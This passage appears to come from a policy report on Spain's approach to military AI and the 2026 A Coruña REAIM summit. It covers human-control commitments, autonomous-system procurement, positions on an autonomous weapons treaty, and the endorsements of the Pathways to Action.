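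In February 2026, López Calderón called the "human in the loop" concept a "non-negotiable legal and moral requirement" for the armed forces, which sounds stricter than either formula. But in the preceding sentence he explained the concept as people remaining "ultimately accountable" for what an AI-enabled system does. A system that fired without waiting for approval could still meet that requirement, provided people answered for its actions. González's press account, *Robles defends the military use of Artificial Intelligence with an "ethical component"*, quotes the passage on responsibility but not the phrase about the loop.

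The speech is therefore good evidence that the armed forces insist on human accountability, but weaker evidence that they require human approval for every use of force. A published rule on which actions need approval, and from whom, would show whether they do.

Other officers at the summit, representing the army, navy and air force, discussed decision-support systems. They agreed that AI should support decisions and that nobody should treat its recommendations as binding orders, Revista Española de Defensa reports. This protects an officer's right to disagree with the software but does not ensure that the officer has the time or information to do so. ACAMI also lists users' overconfidence in AI results as a very serious problem. Millán uses the stronger term "control humano significativo" (meaningful human control) but does not set a test for it.

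### Programmes and purchases

Spain's early military AI projects had little to do with the use of force. In SOPRENE, which ran from 2018 to 2020, the ministry used neural networks to plan maintenance on navy ships based on their condition. Slides by Ministerio de Defensa (2022) also list projects to maintain land vehicles and support maritime surveillance. This kind of work does not involve selecting targets, though a wrong prediction may leave a ship in port or let a part fail.

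Two recent projects involve more autonomy. In April 2026 the ministry launched a pre-commercial purchase of a heavy unmanned ground vehicle, meaning that it pays for the development of a product not yet on the market. The vehicle is to be modular and suitable for civilian and military use, according to a press digest by the Zaragoza chamber of commerce (Cámara de Zaragoza, 2026). The digest describes the vehicle as "guided", which suggests some role for an operator, but it does not explain how much the vehicle may do alone or mention weapons. A modular design could allow weapons to be added later, and a vehicle that had carried supplies under one set of rules would then need a different set.

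In May 2026 the ministry presented companies with plans for an undersea surveillance system. It would combine a network of sensors with autonomous underwater stations that can operate discreetly for long periods without a mother ship, according to Ministerio de Defensa's *Presentación del reto tecnológico* (2026). The system is meant to give early warning, monitor continuously and protect infrastructure. The design includes a command-and-control network, so people would presumably receive the warnings and decide how to respond. Losing contact is a likely problem under water, and it is not publicly known what the stations may do when that happens.

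The undersea project was still in preliminary market consultation, so detailed rules may follow. Both projects are also useful tests of whether the ministry applies the Strategy, which requires a defined use and clear human oversight from the development stage. If it does, the contract documents should include these requirements.

### Spain's position on a treaty on autonomous weapons

Spain has supported international rules on autonomous weapons since at least 2024, but it has been cautious about their legal form. In May 2024 it told the United Nations that it favoured a "two-tiered approach" based on prohibition and regulation. Sweden explained that under this approach, states would ban weapons that cannot be used in line with international law and regulate other systems with autonomous features. In the same collection of submissions, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka called for a legally binding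 instrument, but Spain did not.

Six months later, in a paper for the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, Spain urged them to study the implications of these weapons further while "advancing towards an international regulation". Spain's *Documento de trabajo* (2024) does not mention a treaty or a deadline.

Spain's position became firmer in September 2025, when it joined the statement in favour of negotiations on autonomous weapons. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists Spain among the 39 parties to the convention that supported it. The group considered the experts' draft a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. Spain was early in taking this step, and Stop Killer Robots reported that more than 70 states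 had done the same by August 2026.

The expert group's chair told a meeting recorded by the United Nations that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The convention's review conference in November was then due to decide the next steps. ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026) reports that, according to observers, 98 countries backed a treaty there. Spain was probably one of them, given its earlier statements, but no public list of the countries has been found.

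Spanish coverage of the outcome was gloomy. *La ONU se queda sin ley para los robots asesinos* (Qué!, 2026) reported that the week had produced no treaty, only a commitment to keep discussing options. That understates the 21 November decision to start developing an instrument.

Spain made no known statement at the conference or about its result, so its last known position is that of September 2025, when it was ready to negotiate on the existing draft and had not insisted that the result be binding. If Millán describes the Strategy correctly, Spain already applies a stricter rule to its own forces than the two-tiered approach it supports abroad, which would allow some autonomous weapons under regulation.

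## How Spain prepared the A Coruña summit, and its result

Spain was publicly known as the next host from the spring of 2025, but it announced the summit's dates only two months in advance. The resulting text, the Pathways to Action, is more specific about procedure than the Blueprint, and fewer states endorsed it.

### From Seoul to the announcement

In January 2025, four months after the Seoul summit, a third summit still had no announced host. The earliest known document to name Spain as host is Spain's own UN paper of April 2025, which mentioned a summit later that year. Preparations had begun by May, when Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands consulted Asia-Pacific governments in Seoul.

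The summit was then postponed from September 2025 to February 2026, according to Bruun and colleagues. They give no reason for the delay, and there is no known public explanation from Spain or its partners. South Korea kept the series going in the meantime by launching the Global Commission's report at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025.

In November 2025 Spanish defence officials, companies and universities held a two-day conference in Jaén. *1st Information Days on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the event page from the state-owned defence engineering company Isdefe, lists legal and ethical problems, training specialists, and practical uses in cybersecurity and logistics among the conference's themes. At least five of the speakers it names also appear in the A Coruña programme, including the chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry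 and NATO's responsible AI officer, so the conference seems to have served partly as a rehearsal for the summit.

Most of the formal steps came in the last nine weeks:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | The government announces the dates and invites proposals for sessions |
| 14 December | The call for proposals closes |
| 16 December | The cabinet authorises up to €3 million |
| 11 January 2026 | Registration closes for delegates who need a visa |
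| 21 January | The state and the city sign their agreement |
| 26 January | Registration closes for other delegates; the city authorises spending on the organising contract |
| 31 January | The official gazette publishes the agreement |
| 4 and 5 February | The summit takes place |

The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Program (Tentative)* lists the registration deadlines, and the minutes of A Coruña City Council (2026) record the city's decision. The council also approved the tender documents at that meeting, nine days before the opening. Governments may have received invitations before December, but outside groups had only ten days to propose a session.

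### Money and division of work

The cabinet had to approve the money because the relevant budget line had no initial funding, according to the Spanish Ministry of Finance's *Autorizados compromisos de gasto para permitir al Ministerio de Asuntos Exteriores* (2025). The cabinet set a ceiling of €3 million for 2026. Five weeks later, the agreement with the city capped the state's payment at €2 million. The agreement, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 22 de enero de 2026, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2026), does not explain the difference.

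Neither figure is the cost of the summit. The city had to document its spending and return any surplus to the Treasury, but no final account has been found. The payment covered the congress centre, with the services set out in the contract, and an official lunch or dinner, but not the Interior Ministry's security operation. The Finance Ministry described the arrangement as co-financing, but the agreement does not give a figure for the city's own contribution.

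The Foreign Ministry was responsible for regional consultations, visas, accreditation and communications. It shared responsibility with the ministries of defence and digital transformation for the content, the programme and the invitations to foreign authorities. The city had to hire a venue with a plenary hall for at least 1,500 people, rooms for parallel sessions and space for a company exhibition. It also arranged transport and helped with accommodation and traffic.

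A Coruña became the venue because the city offered to host the summit. It expected a significant economic impact and more public visibility, according to the Boletín Oficial del Estado. The government also noted that A Coruña is the seat of AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, which supported the summit's organisation. That connection is mostly symbolic, since the EU's AI Act, the main law AESIA supervises, does not cover purely military systems.

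### Aims, programme and attendance

Spain wanted the summit to turn principles into practice. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spain will host an international summit on the responsible use* (2025) states the aim of advancing towards "realistic, concrete and progressive measures". The ministry's *Summit 2026* gives a second aim of closer cooperation between experts from different regions and sectors. Spain also hoped to influence the UN. Its agreement with the city mentions preparing for further deliberations and "eventuales negociaciones" (possible negotiations) in the General Assembly.

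The organisers planned three connected themes, from understanding the technology to its military applications and then to governance. The final programme, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), opens with a plenary on artificial general intelligence, AI agents and human control. Later sessions cover autonomous weapons, explainability, maintenance and logistics, confidence-building between states, and possible "red lines" for nuclear weapons. A two-part session covers the regional consultations. Three days before the summit, that session's speakers from France, Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands had still not been named.

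The programme included half an hour on the second afternoon for the final statement but no time to negotiate it, so governments presumably settled the wording beforehand or in private.

Spain invited ministerial delegations from 160 countries, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQs*. The ministry's *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 people registered and that over 80 delegations from countries and international organisations attended. Revista Española de Defensa reports more than 1,000 participants from some 85 delegations. The two sets of figures are compatible if some people registered but did not attend. By any of these counts, the summit was smaller than the one in Seoul.

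A storm disrupted the Spanish government's part in the summit. On the first day, it diverted Defence Minister Margarita Robles's plane to Santiago de Compostela, and she missed the opening. She arrived later and met her counterparts from Bolivia, Cape Verde, Kenya, North Macedonia and Mauritania. The Diplomat in Spain's *Storm prevents Albares from participating in the world summit* reports that on the second day, the plane carrying Foreign Minister José Manuel Albares and Digital Transformation Minister Óscar López had to return to Madrid. Alberto Ucelay, the Foreign Ministry's director general for foreign and security policy, closed the summit instead. There is no sign that the storm affected the text or the number of endorsements.

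### What the Pathways to Action adds

REAIM's Pathways to Action has 28 paragraphs. The first seven give background and end with "we invite all stakeholders, as applicable", which introduces a list of actions. The text is therefore as voluntary as the Blueprint, but many of the actions are ones a government can take domestically rather than discuss at a meeting.

| Subject | Blueprint, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
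|---|---|---|
| Design | Principles for development, deployment and use (9) | Responsible use built in from the earliest planning (9) |
| Testing | Commitment to discuss safeguards, including testing (10) | Testing requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement (15) |
| Legal review | Encouraged (11) | "Conduct" reviews, in line with existing obligations (16) |
| Tracing decisions | Personnel able to trace outputs (9(f)) | Audit trails and incident reporting (18) |
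| National organisation | Strategies, standards and policies (8) | A national focal point (21) |
| Human role | Appropriate involvement, with measures on judgement and control over force (9(e)) | Judgement not replaced by decision-support systems; factors for deciding on involvement (12) |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement (5) | No clause |

"Responsible by design", in paragraph 9, means dealing with legal and ethical requirements throughout a system's life, from planning to retirement, instead of adding safeguards to a finished product. The emphasis on this idea comes from the Global Commission's report, according to paragraph 4. This approach matters in procurement because detailed records may be expensive or impossible to add later if the ministry didn't ask for them in the contract.

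If a navy buys software that picks out suspicious boats from coastal radar, under paragraph 14 it should consider a risk assessment before deployment, including the risk that the software mistakes fishing boats for smugglers, and update the assessment as conditions change. Paragraph 15 links each system to defined uses the navy has tested it for, so good results on one busy coast would not justify using the software to select targets in wartime. Under paragraph 18, the navy would keep records and have a way to report incidents. After a wrongful boarding, investigators could use those records to find out what the software recommended and what the crew did. Paragraph 20 covers this process under after-action reviews.

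These provisions vary in strength. States should "conduct" legal reviews, "maintain" audit trails and "ensure" that operators and commanders receive training, but they need only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the designation of a focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Revista Española de Defensa lists "conducting risk assessments" among the measures, which is firmer than the wording of paragraph 14.

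Paragraph 10 makes states and individuals accountable for omissions as well as actions. This is a useful addition for systems that run with little intervention, where a commander's mistake may be failing to stop something. Paragraph 11 covers assurance, the methods for establishing that a system is reliable and secure, and warns that rapid advances may outpace these methods. It mentions artificial general intelligence and "even" artificial superintelligence, but has no separate safeguards for either.

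Paragraph 23 suggests that states hold voluntary exchanges on national policies and methods of legal review, arrange visits to facilities and joint exercises, and set up ways to communicate in a crisis. Much of this applies only where national security permits. The text sets no deadlines and does not require governments to report their actions to each other.

The summit's result meets part of Spain's aim. Outsiders could ask a defence ministry whether it has appointed a focal point or written testing requirements into its procurement rules, and get a yes or no answer. Few provisions in the Blueprint are as easy to check.

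### Human control and nuclear weapons

Spain had made human control of military AI a goal of the summit, but the phrase "human control" does not appear in the Pathways to Action. In its FAQs, the Foreign Ministry wrote that the summit should help to establish that military AI must always remain under human responsibility and control, "especially in critical decisions such as the use of force", and it stressed the same point in its closing press release. The release describes what Spain emphasised as host and so does not misstate the text, but a reader could easily assume that the participants had agreed to this wording.

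Paragraph 12 instead provides that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". For military AI in general, the nature and degree of human involvement should be "appropriate" given the context, the function, the technology, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. These factors give more guidance than the Blueprint does. A commander could, for example, cite fatigue to justify limiting how many recommendations an officer reviews in a shift. But the text sets no minimum level of involvement and has no separate provision on the use of force, so it is weaker than the Blueprint on the use of force.

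Spain's documents also describe the summit's starting point, the Blueprint, inconsistently. The FAQs repeat the background page's mistake of attributing the phrase "meaningful human control" to the Blueprint. But the agreement with the city reproduces in Spanish the Blueprint's wording on appropriate human involvement, so the ministry knew the correct phrase.

Nuclear weapons are the other clear omission. The summit discussed them, but its final text, the Pathways to Action, has no counterpart to paragraph 5 of the Blueprint. The organisers have not publicly explained why. One plausible reason is that fewer states would have signed a text that covered the subject. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that in November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions.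 On the same day, the broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The full Assembly later adopted the nuclear resolution, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations.

### Who endorsed the text

Thirty-five of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text on 5 February, according to Waldersee's Reuters report from the summit, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The endorsers included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The proportion is approximate because Spain counted international organisations among its delegations.

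A later, undated list from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 45 states, including Spain, so at least ten joined after the closing day. The total is still lower than at the earlier summits, where 57 states endorsed the Call to Action and 61 the Blueprint on the day. At least 16 of the states that supported the Blueprint in Seoul are therefore missing from Spain's list.

The most important absentee is the United States, which had endorsed both earlier texts. It is also the only absentee among the nine Blueprint supporters that South Korea named to the press. China had endorsed only the Call to Action, although Waldersee reported that it had endorsed neither earlier agreement. The other absentees cannot all be identified without a full list of the states that endorsed the Blueprint.

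Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members are on Spain's list of supporters. The exceptions are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That tension may have mattered less to these five than something in the summit text or its timing, because all five had co-sponsored UN resolution 80/58 on military AI, which the United States opposed. Of the five countries whose defence ministers met Robles during the summit, only Kenya is on the list.

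### Why the United States and China stayed out

The US is not known to have officially explained its decision in A Coruña. The closest evidence is its statement on its vote against the UN resolution three months earlier. Klare quotes the delegation's objection to a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The Pathways to Action creates no such regime, but its supporters want it to contribute to UN discussions, which the US government had just opposed. The decision therefore probably had more to do with the change of administration since Seoul than with any particular paragraph of the document.

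China sent a delegation led by Li Chijiang, a senior arms control official, and used the meeting to present its own policy. In the Foreign Ministry's account, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China calls for weapon systems to remain under human control at all times and for governance based on broad consensus, with the UN playing its due role. China declined to endorse the summit text, although its own stated position on human control is stronger.

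The account does not explain China's refusal. A commentary by Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, suggests that China objected to the vague idea of "responsible use" and feared that the rules would preserve Western states' lead. Jin adds that China needs freedom to develop its own systems. This is informed opinion, not a government statement, but the preference for the UN is consistent with China's conduct, since China was not among the ten states that opposed resolution 80/58 or abstained.

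Some of the explanations conflict. According to Jin, both powers considered the declaration too general and too weak to sign. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Afina's explanation is better supported for the overall fall in endorsements, which came as the text became more concrete. Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans described the underlying problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

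In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a bilateral agreement in Shenzhen that humans must stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither government explained how this would work.

### After the summit

In his closing speech, Ucelay called for the summit's conclusions to become part of the UN's open debates. Resolution 80/58 had already fixed the next step at the UN on 1 December 2025, three days before Spain announced the dates for A Coruña. The Netherlands and South Korea, the founders of REAIM, had sponsored the resolution, so they were also leading the UN process. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) described that process as more formal than the summits and more inclusive for states.

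The resolution's informal exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were open to all states, international organisations, the Red Cross, academics and civil society, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and voluntary pledges. Russia firmly opposed any binding measures, and the meeting reached no consensus on what to do, although most participants thought further consultations would be useful. UNODA was to submit a factual summary to the First Committee in the autumn. Spain's contribution to the Geneva meeting is not publicly documented.

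Spain scheduled a second national conference in Soria for 22 and 23 September 2026, as a continuation of the one in Jaén. According to Isdefe's *II Conference on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, its aims were to maintain a permanent channel between the defence ministry and Spanish technology companies, encourage national development of responsible AI and involve universities. Another aim concerned Spain's position within a "REAIM NEXUS framework", which the announcement does not define. No published conclusions from Soria have been found.

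Ten months after the A Coruña summit, no host for a fourth REAIM summit is publicly known. The Soria announcement refers to "upcoming REAIM summits" and paragraph 28 of the Pathways to Action refers to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but neither names a country. By comparison, Spain was publicly known as the next host within seven months of the Seoul summit.
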